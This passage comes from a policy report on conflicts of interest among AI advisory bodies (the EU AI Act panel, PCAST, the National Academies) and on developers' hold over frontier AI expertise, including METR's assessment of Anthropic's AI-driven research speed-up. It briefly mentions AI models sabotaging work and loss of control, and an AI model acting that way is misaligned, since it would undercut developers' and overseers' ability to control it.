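The European Union's AI Act (2024) provides for another scientific panel, with a stricter rule about ties to companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the experts and pays for the panel. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members. Members must have current scientific or technical expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Each must write a declaration of interests, which the Commission must publish. The Act also requires the Commission's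 AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, to set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

The public declarations improve on the Academies' confidential forms because a journalist or a rival company could read one and point out a missing consultancy. But the term "provider" is broad, and could include a hospital that has built its own diagnostic software or a university laboratory that has put a model on the market. If the Commission read the rule strictly, it might exclude researchers with no link to a frontier developer. Independent testing organisations are another difficult case, because some work for the developers under contract.

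The panel has a more direct role than the other bodies described here. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer that it needs for its work. The Commission doesn't have to agree, but POST advisers and members of the UN panel have no similar powers. For example, if the panel suspected that a model could help novices make a pathogen, and the developer refused to share its test results, the panel could explain why it needed them and ask the Commission to use its legal powers.

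These powers help explain the strict independence rule. An alert could lead to costly action against a company, and an expert who worked for a competitor would have a reason to support it. But the panel advises the people who enforce the law, and members of the European Parliament may not see its work at all. The Act doesn't require outside peer review of an alert, which would be hard to do quickly while protecting commercial secrets.

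### The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the president and may recommend policies. Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), allows up to 24 members. The president appoints those from outside the government, who receive travel expenses but no pay. The Department of Energy covers the council's costs. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's purpose as strengthening American leadership in science and technology.

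For more than a year after the order, Congress knew little about the council. In early 2026, a group of House Democrats asked the White House who its members were and what it planned to do, as FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* reported. The White House named the first 13 members on March 25:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, whose companies both build frontier AI;
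- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies design AI chips;
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, whose companies supply data centers and servers;
- the investors Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg;
- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run nuclear energy companies;
- John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

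Earlier councils, by contrast, were mostly academics. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that eight of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The other five ran research divisions or were chief technology officers. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* reports that 19 of the 28 members of President Biden's council, not counting its chairs, were academic researchers.

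All 13 advisors have a financial stake in AI, according to R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026), though some stakes are much more direct than others. Nvidia made $216 billion in revenue in the previous year, nearly 90% of it from data centers and AI. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI. DeWitte's company, Oklo, has agreed to supply nuclear power for Meta's data centers, and his disclosed shares in Oklo were worth about $513 million in March. The case against Martinis, based on a quantum computing start-up he co-founded, is the weakest.

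Suppose these 13 people were candidates for an Academies committee on whether to require tests of frontier models before release. Zuckerberg would have a clear conflict because Meta would have to pay for the tests. So would Brin if he still holds a substantial stake in Google's parent company, and Andreessen if he shares in the profits from his firm's investments. Huang and Su are harder cases because tests might slow down the developers that buy their chips, but those developers might also need more chips to run the tests. DeWitte and Mumgaard are even further removed, since tests would affect their companies only through demand for electricity. Martinis could probably join the committee.

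### The ethics rules for council members

Under federal ethics law, members of advisory committees are either special government employees, who work for the government part-time, or representatives, who speak for an outside group such as an industry. Many federal ethics rules cover special government employees but not representatives, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Appointment to Advisory Committee as “Representative” versus SGE* (2003). The White House doesn't seem to have said publicly which status the 13 members have. Trump's order doesn't settle the question, because it mentions both "distinguished individuals and representatives" from outside the government.

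If the members are special government employees, the most important rule is Section 208 of Title 18, a criminal law. It bars them from working on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. The Academies use almost the same test, but Section 208 applies only to particular matters, which concern specific parties or an identifiable group such as one industry. How much it restricts Zuckerberg or Huang therefore depends on what the council is discussing.

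The council might first discuss whether loss of control is a serious danger. That question is probably too broad to be a particular matter, so every member could take part.

It might then discuss whether developers of the largest models should have to test them, which affects an identifiable group of companies. Zuckerberg's job at Meta would not necessarily keep him out, because advisory committee members have an exemption for conflicts that come from outside employment. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*, the exemption applies only if the matter has no special or distinct effect on the member's employer and the member is an employee, not a contractor. It also doesn't cover shares. Zuckerberg's shares in Meta would therefore still disqualify him, and they are far too large for the separate exemption for small holdings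 of securities.

If the council discussed whether a government laboratory should buy chips from Nvidia or AMD, the employment exemption wouldn't apply, because the decision concerns two specific companies. Huang and Su would both have to stay out of the discussion, even if they owned no shares.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* also allows an agency to exempt a particular member of an advisory committee from the ban. The official responsible for the appointment must review the member's financial disclosure and certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is easier to meet than the Academies' rule on unavoidable conflicts, because the government can grant a waiver even if equally qualified people without a conflict are available.

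No waivers for the 13 members seem to be public. The members may be representatives, or officials may think the council's discussions are too broad to need waivers. Officials may also have granted waivers that nobody has published. Members who are special government employees normally disclose their finances confidentially, so outsiders have little to check.

The rules also depend on officials having time to enforce them. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (September 2025) examined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director, Michael Kratsios, co-chairs the council. The White House office had two ethics officials and 17 special government employees on advisory committees. Only four of the eight people due initial ethics training in 2024 had received it. Inspectors also found that two people who had filed their disclosures late had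 conflicts that the office should have dealt with. The inspection took place before Trump named the 13 members, and disclosure had improved by 2025. But a small office would struggle to examine the finances of a dozen investors and executives, some of whom have stakes in hundreds of companies.

The other co-chair, David Sacks, was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until he reached the limit of 130 working days a year for special government employees, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. His financial disclosure listed at least 449 investments in AI, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) promoted a bill that would have required the White House to get the Office of Government Ethics' agreement before exempting someone like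 Sacks from conflict-of-interest rules. This change would be useful because the White House can currently waive those rules for the president's own advisers.

### Should executives advise on their own industry?

One argument for the council's membership is that presidents are entitled to advisers who share their priorities. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Nature that councils have historically reflected the administration's priorities, and that this one was about what he would expect from Trump. AI and quantum technology top the administration's research agenda, and nuclear power is another of its aims.

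Supporters can also argue that people who run companies know things that academics don't. Huang knows how quickly Nvidia can produce chips, and Brin came out of retirement in 2023 to lead Google's work on AI. Executives can promise action. If Zuckerberg agreed that developers should report serious incidents, he could order Meta to start the next day. Several also have technical training. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Su and Martinis outstanding.

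Critics of the council focus on its members' financial interests. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would advise on, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, called the council a way for its members to lobby the president without hiring lobbyists. The group's openly hostile report predicted the council's advice from the members' investments, before the council had given any. But the investments are real, and most would count as conflicts under the Academies' rules if the council's advice affected the companies its members had invested in.

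Others object to the gaps in expertise. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the council had no biologist and only one university researcher. Friedberg runs a company that breeds crops using genetic techniques, so the council has some experience of biotechnology, but that doesn't necessarily include knowing how someone might make a pathogen.

The argument for including practitioners is good, but it supports appointing people who do the technical work rather than chief executives. A council on AI risk would benefit from someone who runs safety tests at an AI developer, someone who defends a bank against hackers and someone who screens orders for synthetic DNA. Chief executives have the largest financial stakes in their companies and often know less about this work than their staff do. Earlier presidents, including Trump in his first term,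 mostly chose research heads and chief technology officers from industry. Those appointees also had conflicts of interest, but were usually closer to the technical work.

The order lets Trump appoint up to 11 more people and lets the council set up technical advisory groups. He could use either route to bring in specialists.

### The council's report on AI risk

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, decided to commission a report from the council. The report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to a White House account that NDTV published. The account gave no deadline, and no report seems to have come out by early December.

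The council's members will probably not write it themselves. They mostly work through subcommittees, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, do much of the drafting. This helps because people without shares in the companies can collect and describe the evidence. But the members decide what the council will endorse, and they could drop an unwelcome recommendation without changing any of the facts. The law on advisory committees generally requires the full council to meet in public, though its subcommittees can usually meet in private. The law doesn't require outside peer review.

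Sacks has already taken a position on the subject. In September, the month before the council got the assignment, he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that political actors had a reason to encourage it before the election (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also said the risks were manageable and that companies unable to make their products safe should step aside. He may be right, but the Academies would ask whether someone with such firm public views could still change his mind.

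Members of Congress will read the report, and some will quote it as a scientific assessment, but Congress didn't set the question and can't change it. The council's job is to advise a president who has rejected calls for more regulation of AI. According to the White House, the task force that commissioned the report did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. If the report doesn't mention licensing, that may only mean that nobody asked about it.

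A congressional committee could still make the report more useful by asking the council to publish any waivers and list recusals by chapter. Readers would then know, for instance, whether Zuckerberg helped write the advice on testing. The committee could also ask GAO to check the evidence. GAO already works for Congress, and its staff could interview the same companies without giving their executives a vote on the conclusions.

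The original order would have ended the council on January 23, 2027, unless the president extended it. Trump has since continued it, along with other advisory committees (Federal Register, 2025). Such extensions normally last two years, which would keep the council running until about September 2027.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who pays | Company ties | Who reviews the draft | May it recommend? |
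|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POST (Britain) | The office picks writers, sources and reviewers | Parliament, with outside money for student placements | Company staff may be sources or reviewers | Outside experts | No |
| GAO's science team (US) | GAO | Congress | GAO asks experts about interests and may keep those who have one | Affected agencies and, often, outside experts | Technology assessments give options |
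| STOA (European Parliament) | The parliament hires contractors | The parliament | Contractors declare that they have no conflict | Research service staff | Studies often give options |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the writers, and governments nominate an advisory panel | Mainly the British government | Companies may review, and readers see contributors' affiliations | Advisory panel, companies and civil society groups | No |
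| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The UN and governments | Members disclose conflicts and serve in a personal capacity | Mainly the panel itself | No |
| EU AI Act scientific panel | The European Commission | The European Commission | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests | No outside review required | It gives advice and can issue alerts |
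| PCAST (White House) | The president | The Department of Energy | Members may run affected companies, and the ethics rules depend on their legal status | No outside review required | Yes, to the president |

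## Why do the leading developers hold so much of the expertise?

Most people who have trained a frontier model work for a developer or used to, mainly because few organisations can afford the computing power. Those that can afford it publish little of what they learn. But outsiders lack some kinds of frontier AI expertise much more than others.

### What insiders have

Engineers learn to train large models mainly by running experiments, many of which fail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models. Someone who worked on those experiments knows which methods failed. A professor who reads the company's papers usually doesn't, because companies rarely publish their failures.

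Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, and keep records of what the models do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, lists some of the evidence the company held, including results of internal monitoring and details of a staff survey that an outside scientist could not have run.

Repeating an experiment can take more computing power than any university has. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A university with 500 of these chips, a large cluster by academic standards, would need about 80 years to repeat the training.

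| Kind of expertise | Who has it | What a university scientist can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of training the largest models | Developers' current and recent staff | Theory, and experience with smaller models |
| Access to unreleased models | Developers, and the few outsiders they let in | Tests after release |
| Records of incidents and use | Developers, with some held by customers and victims | Surveys of users, and analysis of what companies disclose |
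| Test results | Developers, which publish a selection | New tests, and repeats on released models |
| Computing power to repeat an experiment | Developers and large cloud companies | Small-scale repeats |

Academics can contribute a lot to testing, because they can design a good test without having trained the model. Sayash Kapoor, who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Older tests of an AI agent that books flights checked only whether it had booked the right flight. Kapoor argues that testers need to look at every step the agent took, because it could make a huge mistake along the way and still pass.

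Outsiders can also study smaller models. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The institute publishes the model's training data and code, so a scientist can check how a behaviour arose. But a small model may not show the behaviour that worries legislators most, such as hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack.

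### Industry's share of models, people and money

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 and collaborated with universities on another five. Universities made one by themselves. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. These figures come from Epoch AI, which chooses the models by hand for reasons such as record-breaking performance or frequent citation, so they leave out many small academic models.

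Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how much data they used. Fudan University notes in a commentary on the AI Index that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

Companies have built most of the largest AI models for several years. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

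The figures for new researchers are less one-sided. According to Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026), of the people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, 288 went into industry, 145 into academia and nine into government. Industry's share of these graduates fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, while the number entering academia nearly doubled. Universities still attract new AI researchers, but those researchers can't examine the inside of an unreleased model.

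Industry's share of research funding is harder to measure because companies don't consistently separate research from product development. Ahmed and colleagues compared $1.5 billion of AI funding from non-defence US agencies in 2021 with more than $340 billion of industry spending worldwide, but the second figure includes much more than research. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing alone in 2024, more than half the National Science Foundation's budget of about $9 billion, which covers every field of science.

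Companies help fund the standard source of such figures. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the AI Index, lists Google and OpenAI among its supporting partners. This funding doesn't make the model counts wrong, and Epoch AI publishes the data behind them. But a National Academies committee that wanted to avoid company money entirely would struggle to find sources.

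### Company money in universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), the best-known study of AI academics' ties to industry, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla used public information, such as CVs, to look up the funding of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. The study covered only four leading universities, where company money may be unusually common, and it predates ChatGPT.

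A broader 2023 study by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues used 78,187 papers on language processing and 701 authors' résumés. Industry's presence among authors was steady for years, then grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. There seems to be no similar count for 2025 or 2026, so advisory bodies have to discover industry ties one expert at a time, and the dispute over evidence-based policy showed that researchers don't always list them.

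Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies have more influence over research than most industries do. A company that regulation might affect both controls the data about its products and pays for much of the research on them. It doesn't have to falsify anything, because it can:

- keep unwelcome internal research private, with the help of nondisclosure agreements;
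- publish the studies that make its products look good;
- design studies in ways that are unlikely to find harm;
- fund academics whose views already suit it;
- limit outsiders' access to data.

In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, for example, Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical standard, counting a result as significant if *p* was below 0.1. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 election used a stricter method. It found a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who stayed off the platform, with a *p*-value of 0.015. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, which raised the *p*-value to 0.076, the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold.

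This shows inconsistency, but not necessarily manipulation. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the two studies had different teams.

The point about funding matters more for advisory bodies. If a company gives unrestricted grants only to professors who already doubt that AI is dangerous, those professors can hire more students, publish more papers and become more likely choices for a committee, without anyone having to change their mind. The National Academies' exception for unrestricted, merit-based grants doesn't address which professors a company chooses to support.

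Most of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' examples are about social media. One about language models is Timnit Gebru, a researcher who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a critical paper. They say Google fired her, but Google said she resigned. Frontier developers do publish a lot of alarming material about their own products, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack. They may want a reputation for honesty, or may not mind if their models seem powerful. But outsiders can't tell what the developers chose not to publish.

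### Outside experts and their ties

Former employees know the most about how developers work, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 has never seen the company's current models. Many also kept shares in their old employer, so they benefit financially if it succeeds. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and some feared losing their equity if they refused. OpenAI dropped the policy after Vox reported on it.

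Nonprofit evaluators test models and examine companies' safety practices. METR, the best known, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research. METR doesn't seem short of money, since its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, but it can get access to unreleased models only from the companies that develop them.

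Developers can set the terms of that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information. When companies did share more, it was usually under private contracts, and they could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper argues for much deeper independent audits, and some of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which carry out assessments and could gain from more demand for them. But its account of current practice fits other evidence. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what those evaluators published. Anthropic has since agreed that it can't veto METR's findings, but SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with more limited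 access, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Philanthropies pay for much of the research that companies don't, and some have firm views of their own. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has for years prioritised catastrophic AI risk and funded people who work on it. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A sceptical legislator may see one of its grants as a tie, even if the academic who holds it has no job or shares at a developer.

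Government institutes don't need money from companies or philanthropies. They do need companies to cooperate, and politicians to let them publish.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026, METR began an 11-week study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the improvement came from using AI in the company's own research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. According to extracts in thezvi's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

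METR published its results on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

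Outsiders would have struggled to reach the same estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that Anthropic had finished training three of the models between July and October and hadn't released them. Someone who looked only at released models could have argued that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace.

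Some of the evidence from inside access was poor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that this had happened and that some conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

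Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

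Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the redactions. A National Academies committee could quote METR's estimate, but its peer reviewers would have little to check except METR's reputation.

Redactions haven't always mattered this much. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models were justified on balance. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted. The November assessment was harder to publish because it dealt with what was making Anthropic's research faster, which is a trade secret.

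METR has also criticised Anthropic, even though it depends on the company for access and could lose it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In November, METR wrote that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." These serious criticisms are good evidence of independence, although outsiders cannot know whether METR withheld others.

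### The US government's testing centre

The US Commerce Department has its own testing body, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the body's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions.

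Experience at a leading developer can be a political problem. In April, the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. The next director left after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader.

In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order on AI security. The centre continued to test models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told AP.

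There can be good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank's network could help criminals. Some people also think working closely with the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. But the centre could leave dangerous details out of a public summary. Without published assessments, members of Congress have to ask the administration what its experts found, or rely on the developers.

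The centre also has few resources. Its budget is $10 million a year. The British AI Security Institute's budget is about eight times as large according to AP, though Transformer put it at nearly six times, and the institute has more than three times the staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for several major models released in 2026 listed multiple weaknesses that the British institute had found, and none that the American centre had found.

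OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, lobbied for it to keep its powers and get more support. The alternative was more control by security agencies, which might have been quicker to delay a release. A developer can have a commercial reason to support a competent civilian tester, so legislators shouldn't take that support as proof that the tests are lenient.

### Questions that do not need company insiders

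Legislators also ask many questions that developers' engineers aren't especially qualified to answer. Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital's computers, and Congress wants to decide whether the developer or the business that used the agent should pay. Legal scholars have studied similar problems with cars, medicines and pollution for decades. The developer's records may contain the facts of a particular attack, but a court can order the company to hand over those records in a lawsuit.

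Labour economists are better placed than AI engineers to say how automation affects wages. Developers have useful data on what their customers ask AI to do, but payroll companies and government agencies have better records of who lost a job.

On biosecurity, Congress might ask whether companies that sell synthetic DNA should have to screen their orders. Microbiologists, DNA suppliers and people who have investigated biological attacks could answer most of that question. A panel would need a developer's help mainly to find out how much an unreleased model can assist a novice.

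People who have run aviation or nuclear regulators would also know more than an AI engineer about designing a licensing agency. They could advise on how to pay inspectors enough to keep them and how to stop the agency from becoming too close to the industry. An engineer at a frontier developer would also have a direct interest in how the agency is designed.

Loss of control is harder for outsiders to assess because much of the evidence is about what happens inside companies. But a panel may need that evidence for only part of its advice. If Congress asked about a law requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour by their agents, outsiders could work out who should receive the reports, how quickly companies should send them, and what the penalties should be. The panel would need the developers' records to say how often such behaviour happens now.

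## What can a panel do when the best-informed experts work for the developers?

The National Academies have faced this problem in two consensus studies of AI, and both times they put company employees on the committee.

### Company ties on two committees

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* had ten authors, three of whom worked for companies, including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, according to the National Academies' biographies. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had twelve authors, at least six of whom had current or recent ties to technology or biotechnology companies.

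| Member | Company tie in the biography | Affiliation in the list of members | Status if the study could directly and predictably affect the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI and work** | | | |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Microsoft | Conflict |
| Nela Richardson | Chief economist of ADP, a payroll company | ADP | Conflict |
| Manuela Veloso | Head of AI research at J.P. Morgan | J.P. Morgan | Conflict |
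| Laura Tyson | Director of Lexmark and Stem | University of California, Berkeley | Conflict |
| **AI in the life sciences** | | | |
| Heidi Howard | Bioethicist at Google DeepMind, who heads chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations of language models | University College Cork | Conflict |
| Ethan Jackson | Leads Microsoft's AI platform for biosecurity | Microsoft | Conflict |
| Bradley Malin | Consultant to Microsoft on data privacy, pay not stated | Vanderbilt University | Conflict if paid, otherwise a relevant relationship |
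| Patrick Boyle | Chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other companies | Ginkgo Bioworks | Conflict |
| Alexander Titus | Vice president for AI at Avidity Biosciences, formerly at Google Cloud | Avidity Biosciences and In Vivo Group | Conflict for Avidity, probably a relevant relationship for Google |
| Gigi Gronvall | "Expert research participant" for OpenAI for ten days in 2024, pay not stated | Johns Hopkins University | Relevant relationship |

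A note under the National Academies' list of members for the AI and work study refers readers to an appendix on an "unavoidable conflict of interest". The list doesn't show whose conflict it was, and neither do the biographies or the project page. Horvitz is the obvious guess, but Richardson and Veloso also worked for companies with a stake in AI. The formal reason for allowing the conflict was presumably the usual one, that the National Academies couldn't find an equally qualified expert without one.

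The note refers to one conflict, so the Academies apparently decided that at least two of the three company employees didn't have one. That decision is debatable, because when the committee called for better workforce data, its examples of companies with such data included LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and ADP, Richardson's employer. Both employers could profit if federal agencies began buying the data. The committee's point about data was still good, and Richardson probably understood payroll records better than anyone else on the committee.

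The life-sciences report doesn't seem to declare any conflicts, and the National Academies' list of members doesn't note any. The ties in the table do appear in the biographies, which are in the last appendix, and on the project page, *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*. But a legislator's assistant who read only the list of members would have taken Howard for a university bioethicist with no link to a frontier developer.

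The Academies may have thought the study was too broad to affect any company directly and predictably. But the National Academies' *A Proposed Framework for Identifying Potential Biodefense Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2017) declared that Boyle had an unavoidable conflict because he worked for Ginkgo. By 2025 he was one of its senior executives, and the new committee was using the risk framework from the earlier project.

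The National Academies' 2021 change to their conflict-of-interest policy probably isn't the whole explanation. After the change, their report *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023) declared four unavoidable conflicts. One concerned an executive at Verily, a sister company of Google DeepMind, and another concerned the head of healthcare AI science at IBM. The report's subject was at least as broad as AI in the life sciences.

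Some of the 2025 recommendations could also bring money to members' employers. The committee wanted federal agencies to support partnerships with companies to generate biological data for training AI. Boyle had given conference talks on using automation to produce such data, and Ginkgo sells laboratory services. The recommendation may well be right, since the committee gave good reasons to think the data were scarce. But the Academies should have explained why they considered Boyle's job a conflict in 2017 but apparently not in 2025.

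### What the life-sciences committee concluded

The committee studied AI tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It asked how much these tools added to the danger that someone would design a biological weapon, and gave different answers for three tasks, according to the report's summary:

- AI tools could already design toxins, including some that might evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The harm would probably be local, because toxins don't spread from person to person.
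- They might predict some features that make an existing pathogen more dangerous, but the data were too poor for them to do this well.
- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

Anyone with a design would still have to make the organism in a laboratory and test it, and the committee found that AI didn't necessarily make this easier. It also thought AI could help detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development.

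Its main advice on risk was an "if-then" strategy. The Defense Department and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would watch for particular datasets and abilities, each of which would trigger a closer assessment. For example, if an AI model could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, the government should assess whether someone could use it to make a weapon.

These were the committee's findings in early 2025, and one was soon out of date. In September 2025 a team led by Brian Hie, who had written the committee's background paper on AI models, announced that it had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked. They were based on a well-studied natural virus and can't infect people, so the work is still far from producing a pandemic weapon, but it is close to the development that the committee said should trigger an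 assessment.

In its introduction, the committee excluded general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama from the study, although it did consider how such models might one day help people use the specialised tools. It saw no classified information and said that it wasn't making a threat assessment.

This choice of scope wasted some of the committee's expertise. Legislators worry that language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Howard led evaluations of that risk, and Gronvall had recently done expert work for OpenAI, but the committee's task was mainly about other tools. The Academies therefore accepted the appearance of a conflict for little benefit. They would do better to settle which questions a study will answer before deciding that they need someone from a developer.

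### Appointing company experts and disclosing their interests

A developer's employee who sits on a committee can contribute to every discussion, including the private ones where members decide what the report will conclude. Horvitz's membership of the AI and work committee shows how useful this can be, because few outsiders could have told the committee as much about GPT-4. OpenAI released the model on March 14, 2023, three days before the committee held a full-day meeting on its final report. Horvitz and his Microsoft colleagues had already been testing an early version, and they published their results the following week as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

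Horvitz's membership also carried a danger. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and many researchers thought the paper's title exaggerated what GPT-4 could do. The other members had to judge his account of a model that most of them had barely used. In a consensus study, one member can also often get a sentence softened by refusing to sign.

Disclosure is supposed to let readers make allowances for this, though some experiments suggest that it can backfire. It also works poorly when it doesn't explain why the panel needed the expert. The 2023 health report lists seven companies in which Amy Abernethy, the Verily executive, owned shares. But it uses one standard paragraph to explain why all four conflicts were unavoidable, so readers don't learn what she knew that nobody else did. POGO has urged the Academies to justify their exceptions publicly and to stop making readers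 search for information about authors' interests. The Academies could do both by listing conflicts beside members' names and adding a sentence about how they looked for alternative candidates.

They still put these disclosures at the back, as in the National Academies' *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026).

Some groups don't try to exclude people with conflicts of interest. *A call to join a collective effort on AI evaluation*, published in 2026, invites people who build AI models or have a financial interest in auditing them. It acknowledges that this creates many conflicts and argues that they make an open process more important. The group will use a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. This makes it harder for one confident executive to dominate. But if most participants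 earn money from testing AI, they may agree that more testing is needed. The organisers could check for this by publishing company employees' answers separately.

### Hearing them as witnesses

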